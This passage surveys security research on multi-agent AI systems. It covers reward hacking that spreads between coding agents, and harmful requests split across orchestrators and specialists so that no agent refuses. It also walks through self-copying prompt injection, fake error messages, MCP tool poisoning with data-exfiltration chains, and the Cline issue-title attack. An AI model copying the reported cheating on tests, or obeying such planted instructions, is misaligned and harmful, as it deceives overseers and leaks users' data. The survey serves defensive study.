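| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The next agent kept the error | 21.3% |
| The next agent weakened it | 19.4% |
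| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| The next agent made the error worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The next agent changed its meaning | 1.6% |

The agents corrected errors much more often than they amplified them, but some of the improvement came from giving less information. A single agent with access to retrieved documents had a worse hallucination score (0.352) than the three-agent chain but better accuracy (0.815). A builder who wants correct and complete answers may therefore gain more from giving one agent good sources than from adding two more agents.

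These results conflict less with Singh and Pawar's than they first seem to. Even without checks, about 39% of the planted figures disappeared before the final financial report, so errors became less common in both studies. The studies differ mainly in what later agents could do about the remaining errors. An agent that sees the original question and several attempted answers can reconsider a doubtful claim, but a reviewer that sees only a finished report cannot tell whether a plausible figure is false, however good its model is.

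### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also pass on ways of breaking the rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, and prohibited writing code just to satisfy particular tests. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test. In most of the experiments, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and could open a record of their teammates' code, with the code often marked as accepted or rejected.

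| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw the cheat still broke the rule. In other experiments, where the system assigned the labels automatically, most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected.

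A teammate's cheat seems to show other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed only its label. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval matters. But 68% is far above the rate for agents working alone, which suggests that many agents copied the code because it showed them how to pass.

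Some agents cheated without an example to copy. When a team's instructions stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained any work. The same statement had a similar effect on agents working alone, and 30 of 68 cheated. A builder can therefore encourage cheating just by describing how the grading works.

The effect also depends on the model. When the record contained one accepted cheat, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that in another study, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result may not hold in other settings.

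Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, the planted cheat did not spread to any of the 3,055 agents.

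Warnings from honest agents helped, especially if they came early. After a teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them.

All the tasks were programming problems that no agent could pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show how readily cheating spreads under pressure, but they are poor evidence of how often it starts in ordinary work.

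Handing a task to a new agent with only written notes seemed to limit the spread of cheating. When agents went on to a new problem themselves, with an empty record, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting the next task with a new agent may therefore keep much of the cheating from carrying over, provided the new agent cannot open the old record.

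## Experiments that attack one agent and several agents on the same task

Dividing a task among agents can make a system easier to misuse, because a team may carry out a harmful request that a single agent would refuse. But the size and direction of the effect depend on the model, the kind of task and the software that links the agents. Most of the evidence concerns users who ask for something harmful. The few direct comparisons that test text planted by outsiders also give mixed results.

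### Harmful requests to one agent and to a team

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to single agents and to teams of agents. The attacker is a malicious user who can only type the request. The requests come from three existing benchmarks: 100 web browser tasks (such as sending a phishing email), 160 requests to write malware, and 44 desktop computer tasks. The researchers compared 13 designs and six models, but tested only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks.

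The simplest team has an orchestrator that plans and one executor that acts. The orchestrator gives the executor a general goal, a detailed plan or one action at a time. In other teams, the orchestrator directs two to four specialists, each with only some of the tools. When there are four specialists on browser tasks, one clicks, one fills in forms, one scrolls and one opens pages. The chain and the mesh have four specialists and no orchestrator.

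The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful task.

| Design | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, general goal | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, detailed plan | 5% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, one action at a time | 3% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
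| Orchestrator and three specialists | 27% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists (star) | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Adding one executor seemed to make GPT-4o slightly safer on browser tasks, but the drop from 10% to 5% of harmful tasks completed is a difference of only five tasks. A team that split the tools between two specialists completed almost four times as many harmful tasks as the single agent. It also completed 95% of harmless browser tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent, so a builder who tested only harmless tasks would have missed the added risk.

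On code tasks, every team did more harm than the single agent. The chain, whose agents design, write, review and test a program in that order, did by far the most. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this sequence resembles normal engineering work, so a request for malware looks like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later agents.

The star topology was the most dangerous of the three on browser tasks and the least dangerous on the other two benchmarks. The desktop figures are weak evidence for any ranking, because 4.5% is two tasks and 15.9% is seven. Some of the low harm rates may also reflect a lack of skill, since GPT-4o completed at most one of 50 harmless desktop tasks in any design, although those tasks were often harder than the harmful ones.

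The choice of model mattered at least as much as the design. These are the rates of completed harmful tasks in the browser:

| Model | One agent | Two specialists | Four specialists (star) | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
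| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% | 35% | 26% | 36% |

Dividing the work weakened safety most in models that were already easier to misuse. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful tasks in the browser, and on code tasks it completed no harmful requests in most designs and two of 160 in the chain. It did worse on the desktop, where it completed 11.4% of harmful tasks alone, 15.9% with an orchestrator and one executor, and 6.8% with four specialists. The four-specialist team may have done less harm because it got less done, since it completed only 22% of harmless desktop tasks, compared with 42% for the single agent.

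### How much of the goal each agent sees

In one browser task, the user asked for an email that impersonates a vendor and mentions an invented meeting to get confidential project details from a manager. GPT-4o refused when it worked alone. In the team with four specialists, the orchestrator had one specialist fill in the address, subject and message, and then had another click "Send". Each instruction described a routine action, no agent refused, and the phishing email was sent.

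The specialists could not have known the purpose unless the orchestrator told them, because each call starts with a fresh context that contains the specialist's standing instructions and the orchestrator's message, but not the user's request or the other specialists' work. Hagag and colleagues therefore propose that risk depends on how much of the goal each agent sees. Agents in the mesh can see the whole goal and refuse independently, which could explain why the mesh did so well in the browser.

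Hagag and colleagues offer this as one interpretation, and parts of their own data do not fit it:

- The orchestrator sees the full request in every star. With one executor, GPT-4o refused 82% to 94% of harmful browser tasks at the planning stage, but with specialists it refused only 40% to 45%. The specialists' narrow view cannot explain why the orchestrator stopped refusing.
- If seeing the whole goal were enough, the mesh should have been the safest team everywhere. It did slightly worse than the star on code and desktop tasks.
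- Giving every agent a shared record of the others' actions and reasoning should have helped. In the browser star, harmful completions went from 31% to 33%, and in the code star they rose from 17.5% to 23.8%. They fell clearly only in the code mesh, from 20.6% to 15%.

Part of the explanation may be that no agent is responsible for the whole task. Hagag and colleagues suggest that orchestrators split up requests without checking whether they are safe, while specialists check only their own step. Specialists can still catch some harmful requests. On code tasks with two specialists, 14% of requests were refused at the planning stage and a specialist refused another 36%. The total of 50% is still far below the single agent's refusal rate of 87%.

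The three benchmarks also differ in their tools, their tasks and how the researchers divided the work, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of seeing the goal. A cleaner test would keep the team and its tools the same and change only whether each specialist receives the user's original request.

### Large differences within one topology

Two systems with the same topology can behave very differently. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeAgents, a Microsoft framework for running the same safety tests on different multi-agent software. The paper compares a single agent with five team architectures on four benchmarks. Three are centralised, with an orchestrator in charge, and two are decentralised, with agents that pass work directly to one another.

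RedCode tests whether agents run harmful code, SafeArena gives them harmful tasks on copies of real websites, and AgentHarm covers harmful tool use. Agent Security Bench (ASB) adds a malicious instruction to a harmless request. The table shows how often the agents, all running on GPT-4o, fully completed the harmful task.

| Architecture | RedCode | ASB | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
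| One agent | 63% | 82% | 46% | 57% |
| Magentic, centralised | 84% | 93% | 34% | 29% |
| LangGraph, centralised | 53% | 76% | 17% | 19% |
| OpenAI Agents, centralised | 70% | 71% | – | – |
| Swarm, decentralised | 73% | 99% | 16% | 66% |
| LangGraph, decentralised | 25% | 84% | 18% | 28% |

Arora and colleagues report no SafeArena result for OpenAI's software, and its outcomes on AgentHarm add up to 113%, so both cells are blank.

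Only seven of the 18 team results are worse than the single agent's, whereas Hagag and colleagues found teams more vulnerable in most of their configurations. Results also differ widely between products, so the presence of an orchestrator is a poor guide to how easy a system is to misuse. On RedCode, centralised Magentic completed 84% of the harmful tasks and centralised LangGraph completed 53%. On AgentHarm, Swarm's rate was more than twice decentralised LangGraph's.

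A low completion rate can also hide a low refusal rate. On RedCode, centralised LangGraph completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent, but it refused only 12%, while the single agent refused 28%. In another 35% of cases, LangGraph took harmful actions but failed to finish the task, compared with 10% for the single agent. A more capable model in the same team might finish many of those tasks.

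### Refusals that do not stop the task

Arora and colleagues created a measure called DHARMA to find out where a team's defences work or fail. A language model reads the record of each run and classifies it by which agent objected, if any, and whether the objection stopped the task. The planner or a subagent may refuse and end the run, or the rest of the system may ignore its refusal. If no agent objects and the task goes ahead, the run counts as unmitigated execution.

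On AgentHarm, the planner stopped 79% of tasks in centralised LangGraph but only 3% in Magentic, where subagents stopped another 52%. Magentic has no rule that ends the task when its planner refuses to produce a plan, so it calls the subagents anyway and depends on them to refuse. The model also affects which agent refuses. In OpenAI's software, the planner stopped 87% of AgentHarm tasks with GPT-4o but 6% with the smaller Qwen3 30B, where subagents stopped 59%.

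In two runs of the same harmful request, one agent recognised the malicious intent or refused, but another agent still did the work. In Magentic, the orchestrator recognised the intent, but the subagent, which did not have the full request, carried out its part. In LangGraph, the orchestrator missed the danger and passed on the full request. One subagent refused, so the orchestrator gave the job to another, which did it. A builder can prevent the LangGraph failure by having the software treat any refusal as final, but this also stops harmless tasks when an agent refuses by mistake.

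Arora and colleagues attribute part of the danger to step-by-step instructions. Magentic's orchestrator sends its browsing agent one action at a time, such as opening a website or clicking a button, and waits for the result before sending the next. LangGraph's subagents receive larger pieces of work, such as posting content on a site, which give them a better chance of recognising the purpose. On SafeArena, no agent objected in 66% of Magentic's runs, compared with 30% of LangGraph's.

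However, most of that gap comes from the planners. LangGraph's planner stopped 52% of the tasks and Magentic's stopped 3%. Of the tasks that got past the planner, subagents stopped about a third in both systems. These figures therefore do not show that larger instructions made subagents much better at spotting harm, although LangGraph's subagents may have faced harder cases because its planner had probably removed the most obvious ones.

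The browser results from Hagag and colleagues also suggest that splitting a task into small steps is dangerous mainly when the orchestrator accepts the task. GPT-4o had its lowest rate of harm, 3%, in the team whose orchestrator gave one executor a single action at a time. That orchestrator refused 82% of the requests before any action took place.

### Why planted text is a separate question

Results from tests with a malicious user don't show how well agents resist text planted by an outsider. A malicious user's request contains the harmful goal, so an agent that sees the whole request has the best chance of refusing. With planted text, the user's request is harmless, and the agent has to notice an instruction that doesn't belong to the task.

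Dividing the work among several agents could help or hurt here, since a narrow handoff can keep hostile text out but can also hide where an instruction came from. Hagag and colleagues did not test planted text, so their results are relevant to the lamp shop's chat window but don't show whether the shop should split up the agent that reads its mail.

### Instructions that copy themselves

Early research on text planted in multi-agent systems asked whether an attack could get past the first agent. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that it could if the hostile text told each agent to copy it into its own output. In the paper's data-theft example, no single agent has to be able to carry out the whole attack. One agent reads an infected document and passes the instructions on, a second adds private records from a database, and a third writes code that sends the records to the attacker.

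Lee and Tiwari tested teams of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 120 user requests and hostile text in emails, PDFs and web pages. Some of the text told each agent to copy it to the next. Attack success was about 20% lower when each agent saw only part of the message history than when all agents saw everything, because one agent that failed to copy the text could break the chain. With partial histories, text that did not copy itself rarely got past two agents. With a full shared history, it worked slightly better than self-copying text for data theft in teams of more than three agents, probably because each agent had one less thing to do.

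GPT-4o ignored the attacks more often than GPT-3.5 did, but when it accepted them, it carried them out more accurately. GPT-3.5 often garbled the instructions or took no action.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated societies of 10 to 50 agents that chatted in random pairs, with one agent infected from the start. The infection reached every agent by about turn five in the smallest society and about turn 11 in the largest. It soon died out unless the hostile text also tricked the agents into rating it as important, so that they would retrieve it from memory later.

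A similar attack called Morris II spreads between different people's email assistants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an updated version of the Morris II study followed a self-copying message through 20 handovers. The message still copied itself and carried out its task almost 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that Morris II and Prompt Infection both relied on handwritten attacks in specific applications.

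Hostile text does not always spread so easily. In a small group-chat test in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), one agent revealed a secret, but the other two did not repeat it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a six-agent test on older models in which hostile instructions succeeded 43% of the time when placed in tool outputs and 31% of the time when placed in messages between agents.

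### False errors that redirect a team

An attacker can also redirect a team of agents without self-replicating text. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) did this with fake error messages in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. In one example, a user asks to see the contents of a file, which contains a fake security error with an instruction to run the file as a program to gain access. The agent that reads files reports this to the orchestrator, which tells another agent to run the file. The program then gives the attacker control of the computer.

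Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three popular frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. When the hostile text was on a web page, the attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. Success rates for individual models ranged from 2% to 100%. Older styles of planted instruction worked at most 1% of the time on the same systems.

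GPT-4o never ran a malicious program when the user asked for one directly, but the web attack succeeded against teams of agents using GPT-4o in 58% to 90% of runs. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The agent that reads files then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

These results show that safe behaviour in one agent does not guarantee a safe team. Triedman and colleagues did not try the fake errors on a single agent with the same tools, so the results do not establish that a team is easier to attack than a single agent. The wording of the attack may explain much of its success, since older styles of planted instruction almost never worked on the same teams.

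### The same web attacks on one agent and several

Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, used newer models to make the missing comparison between one agent and a team. They kept the user's task, the tools, the browser and the model the same for both. The attacker controlled only web content. The team, built with CrewAI, had a dispatcher, an agent that managed stored passwords, and five specialist agents that could pass work to one another.

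In the phishing attack, the user asks the system to follow a product link in an email. The link leads to a fake Amazon login page at another company's web address, and the attack succeeds if the system enters the user's real password. In the session attack, a purchase fails with an error, and a planted forum post advises uploading a file to fix it. The file contains the data that keep the user logged in.

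| Model | Phishing, one agent | Phishing, team | Session theft, one agent | Session theft, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Each figure covers 36 runs, so small differences may be due to chance, but two differences are large. GPT-5.4 usually resisted the phishing page when it worked alone but not in a team, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern with session theft. In the phishing attack, the team had a safeguard that the single agent lacked, because only the password manager could read stored passwords. But the password manager supplied them when the shopping specialist asked, without checking the website's address.

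In the session attack, one specialist saved the file and reported back. When it later received the order to upload the file, it no longer had the context showing that the file contained login data. Because of the handoff, the specialist couldn't see that the data was sensitive, much as step-by-step instructions can obscure a malicious user's goal.

GPT-5.2 resisted session theft better in a team than alone. Malla and Siby read the logs and found that 22 of the 26 failed attacks on GPT teams failed because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed, not because it recognised the attack. The same mistake would stop legitimate work.

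Safety warnings in the agents' instructions helped single agents more than teams. With the warnings, session theft fell to zero for single agents on three of the four models, but for teams it did so only on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Single agents often avoided the planted post, while teams still tended to reach it.

Malla and Siby also designed an attack that works only against a team of agents. A fake review site asks the visiting agent for its role and says that a second agent must verify the request. A second site then tells that agent to hand the job back to the first. In CrewAI, the resulting loop crashes the run. The attack succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never entered the loop, though it revealed its role in every run without safety warnings. The crash depends on how CrewAI handles unfinished handoffs, so in other software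 the loop might only waste time and money.

### Outside text that becomes an order

A handoff can turn untrusted text into a trusted instruction even when each agent is well protected. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with CaMeL, a defence that splits an agent into two models. One plans the tool calls without seeing outside text, while the other reads that text but cannot choose which tools to call.

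In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The applicant database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both follow their original plans, because their planning models never receive the planted text. But the orchestrator puts the summary into its message to a third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model reads the planted instruction and adds an email to the attacker.

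Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this gap exists in any hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, provided users can ask an agent to base a later call on an earlier result. In any such hierarchy, some request will let untrusted data shape another agent's plan, even if every agent is secure on its own. The proof does not establish how often an attacker could exploit this.

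Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark for planted instructions, to measure how often attacks succeed. They split the benchmark's tools among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. Each model faced 949 attacks without the CaMeL defense.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 28% |
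| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78% |

Flash Lite's low rate is probably partly due to its limited skill, as it completed only 28% of harmless tasks. When CaMeL protected each agent separately, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every remaining successful attack used the route through a handoff. The benchmark's attacks were not designed for that route, so a determined attacker might use it more often. The experiment has no matching attack rates for a single agent, so it does not show whether dividing the tools made the models more or less vulnerable.

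Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, so it does not show that the model is immune. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made about 271,000 attempts to plant instructions that agents would obey without telling the user. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

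## Surveys of public tools and incidents in deployed products

Few public tools could steal data on their own, but many could serve as one step in a theft. Researchers have combined such tools into working attacks on deployed products, and at least one real attacker probably got in through an agent. These cases show which combinations of tools and privileges are dangerous, but not how often attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many agents are in use.

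### What public tools can do

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for those that could take part in a three-phase data theft. The agent reads text in which an attacker has planted an instruction, collects private data and then discloses it to the attacker. These phases correspond to the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

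In one example, a user asks for recent social media posts about a security conference. One post contains instructions for any AI assistant to read a local settings file, which holds access keys, and email it to an outside address for a "security audit". The agent uses a social media tool, a file tool and an email tool. Each works as described, so a scanner that looks for malicious tools would find nothing wrong.

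| Phase | What the tool can do | Tools | Servers with such a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Fetch text that outsiders can write | 487 | 128 |
| Collect | Read private files, messages or records | 406 | 155 |
| Disclose | Send text to an outside address | 190 | 96 |
| Any of the three | | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |

The rows add up to more than the totals because some tools and servers cover more than one phase.

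The researchers classified the tools in two stages. First, a language model read each server's full list of tools, with their descriptions and argument formats, and three reviewers checked its answers. This stage identified 5,666 tools as potentially useful for stealing data. The researchers then tested these tools in Cursor, a coding application with a built-in agent. A program typed a request that named the tool, and the researchers checked whether the tool fetched outside text, read private data or sent data out. Where they could, they used fake secrets, which are easy to recognise in the records. Only 1,062 tools passed this test.

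The other 4,604 tools may not be harmless. About 30% of the servers required accounts or access tokens that the researchers could not easily get. Others needed a database or other software that was expensive to set up, and some did not run reliably. The true share of usable tools in the sample may therefore be higher than 8.7%. The sample includes only servers that users can start with one of two standard commands, so the share may differ for servers that are harder to install.

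Only two tools covered all three phases. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a tool that runs any command and can therefore fetch a web page, open a file and upload it. Only two servers covered all three, so stealing data would usually require the user to have connected several.

Based on the survey's counts, roughly 4% of users who picked five servers at random from the sample would have all three capabilities, compared with 21% of those who picked ten and 60% of those who picked twenty. But real users choose servers that are useful together. Someone who connects web search, files and email to an office assistant has all three capabilities with only three servers.

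### From usable tools to a working theft

A tool that an attacker could use leads to a successful attack only if the agent finds and obeys the planted text. Zhao and colleagues tested how often this happens with ten chains of three tools, chosen mainly from popular servers. Nine chains combined tools from different servers at random, and the tenth used three email tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. For each chain, the researchers put instructions on a web page or in another source, made a routine request that led the agent to read them, and repeated the test ten times. Cursor ran every call without asking for approval.

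Data reached the attacker at least once in nine of the ten chains, and the attack succeeded in 36 of 100 runs overall. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a file and sent it through Gmail, worked in eight of ten runs. The chain that never worked required taking items from a work plan and publishing them as the name of a folder in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when the tools have related functions, although ten chains are too few to establish this.

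They then tested the file-and-Gmail chain with six named models, five applications and three wordings of the planted text.

| Model | Runs in which the file reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 |

The tools were the same throughout, so the survey's count of dangerous tools is little help in predicting how often a particular agent would give up data. The zeros show resistance only to three fixed wordings, and an attacker who keeps revising the text might still succeed.

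Zhao and colleagues report that each model behaved similarly across applications, but GPT-4.1 was an exception. It leaked the file in nine of 15 runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but in only three of 60 runs in the other four applications. The software around a model can therefore greatly affect how often it leaks data, even when the tools and the planted text are the same.

A person who had to approve each call might have stopped some of these thefts. But according to Anthropic figures cited by Zhao and colleagues, about 20% of new users let their agent run everything without approval, and the share rises to over 40% as users gain experience.

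### Flaws that need more than one tool

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger survey, looked for programming flaws in the code of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. It considered an attacker who can call a server's tools in the normal way but cannot change the server's code. The survey's scanner produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a sequence of two to four tools on the same server.

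In one such sequence, a server has one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, such as those that delete files. An attacker can use the first tool to save a blocked command in a file, then run that file with the second. The second tool allows this because it checks the text of the request and not the contents of the file.

Another sequence uses three tools that control a web browser. The agent opens the attacker's page, clicks a button for choosing a file, and then uploads a private file from the user's computer. When Zha and colleagues reported this to the vendor of a widely used browser tool, the vendor replied that the problem fell outside the project's security scope, but fixed it about two weeks later.

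The researchers manually tested 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved a sequence of tools. They then called only the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed sequences, with the same starting conditions and access. The harm did not occur in any of the 19 cases, so testing the last tool alone would have missed all of them.

The 31% figure is a share of the scanner's reports, not of all tools or all real flaws. The 19 confirmed sequences came from only nine of the 100 servers. The scanner also misses some flaws. A version with looser filters led to eight more confirmed sequences on the same servers, but it also produced many more false alarms.

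Larger toolsets seem to produce more of these sequences. Most servers have fewer than ten tools, yet servers with at least 50 accounted for 31% of the reported sequences. This is expected, because ten tools form 90 ordered pairs and 50 tools form 2,450. However, none of the 20 sequences tested came from a server that large, so some of those reported for large servers may be false alarms.

Zha and colleagues did not look for sequences that cross from one server to another. The number of cross-server flaws is unknown, although nine of the ten chains that Zhao and colleagues built crossed servers.

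### Six cases by component

The surveys describe what attackers could use, and the following six cases show how an attack moved through a product or a sample application. Four are researchers' demonstrations and two are real attacks.

| Case | Type | Entry point | What carried the attack | Privilege used | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Demonstration | A tool description or an incoming message | The user's own WhatsApp tool | Reading and sending messages | Chat history or contacts sent to the attacker |
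| Slack | Demonstration | Untrusted text that the agent reads | A tool that posts messages, then an automatic link preview | Reading and posting in private channels | Private text sent to an outside server |
| Amazon Bedrock sample application | Demonstration | A user's chat message | A handoff from a supervisor to a specialist agent | Creating support tickets | A fraudulent refund ticket |
| Claude for Chrome | Demonstration | A fake click by another browser extension | A built-in task | Access to Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar | Private data read without the user's request |
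| Cline | Real attack | Probably the title of a GitHub issue | A tool that runs commands, then a shared cache | A token for publishing software | An unauthorised release with about 4,000 downloads |
| Salesloft Drift | Real attack without prompt injection | Stolen access tokens | A chat product's connection to Salesforce | Reading customer records | Data copied from hundreds of companies |

### Data that leaves through a trusted tool

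In early April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs described tool poisoning in *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Six days later, it published *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), which describes two ways to attack users who have connected an agent to their WhatsApp account.

In the first, the user also installs a malicious server that provides a "fact of the day". Its tool has a harmless description when the user approves it. The next time the server starts, the description contains an instruction to send every WhatsApp message to the attacker's number instead and include the user's chat history. The applications in the test did not tell users when a description changed.

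The agent then sends the data through the genuine WhatsApp tool, without calling the malicious one. Running the malicious server in an isolated environment would not help, because the server only has to supply text.

Cursor asked the user to approve the outgoing message, but the approval window showed only the beginning. The stolen chat history was far to the right, after a long row of spaces, and the window hid its scroll bar. A user could see an unfamiliar phone number and a message that seemed to be one friendly word.

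The second attack needs no malicious server. The attacker sends the user a WhatsApp message, which the agent reads when it lists recent chats. Invariant Labs' original wording failed, so they made the message look like the end of one message record and the start of something more important. The agent then sent the user's contacts to the attacker. Invariant Labs found this slightly harder than using the poisoned description, possibly because developers train models to give less weight to tool results.

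Malicious updates would be hard to spot among ordinary ones. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a study of the MCP registry in August 2026, found that 41% of servers had published more than one version. Most of these updates were probably harmless, but each could have changed a tool after a user had approved it.

A poisoned description can also take effect only after a trigger appears in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack in which the description contains an instruction to forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could instead choose a trigger that appears only in valuable conversations, such as text in the format of an access key. A user who tried the tool a few times before trusting it would probably see nothing unusual.

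An agent that posts only in a private Slack channel can still leak data, so a builder who classed its posting tool as internal would miss this risk. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes an attack on a Slack MCP server that Anthropic published but no longer maintains. Planted text leads the agent to post a link that contains private data, and Slack sends that data to the attacker's server when it automatically previews the link. *MATRA* found the same kind of leak in OpenClaw.

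### A false refund passed between agents

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attacks on a sample application built with Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models and agents. The application helps customers manage their energy use. It has a supervisor agent and three specialist agents for forecasting, solar panels and peak demand. The attacker is an ordinary user of the chat window.

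The attack had four stages. The researchers first sent a message whose reply showed whether requests went through the supervisor or a router, which sends simple requests directly to a specialist. They then asked what kinds of work the application could do. The supervisor was instructed not to reveal its agents, but it described their duties in general terms, and the researchers could work out from this what each agent did.

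Next, they wrote a request for the solar panel agent and told the supervisor to pass it on word for word. Finally, the solar panel agent followed the request and created a support ticket for a refund and free credits, although it was supposed to create tickets only for solar panel problems it could not solve itself. The record of the tool call contained the attacker's text unchanged.

Unit 42's demonstration shows that a handoff can pass on an attack intact, but it is weak evidence that handoffs make applications less safe. Unit 42 did not test a single agent with the same ticket tool, which might have been easier to fool because the attacker would have needed only one message. The researchers also left Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks switched off. When they switched it on, it stopped all the attacks, and they found no flaw in Bedrock itself.

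### From an issue title to a software release

The clearest real case involves Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about 5 million installations. In December 2025, its developers set up a separate agent, running on Claude, to sort the issues people file on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and its title went straight into the agent's prompt. The agent also had a tool for running commands.

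The developers had restricted the agent's GitHub permissions, so it could read the project's code but not change it. However, the agent shared a cache (a store of files that speeds up later jobs) with the job that published a new test version of Cline every night. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains how an attacker could get from one to the other:

1. The attacker files an issue whose title leads the agent to run the attacker's code.
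2. The code fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, which makes GitHub delete the genuine files.
3. The code puts altered files in their place.
4. The nightly job loads the altered files, which gives the attacker access to the tokens for publishing Cline.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found this flaw and describes it in *Clinejection* (2026). When he tested it on a copy of the project, the agent ran his code in every attempt. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model. He worded his test title as a tool error with an instruction to install a missing program, much like the fake errors that redirected teams of agents in Triedman and colleagues' experiments. Installing the program started the harmful code automatically, so the agent could not inspect the code first.

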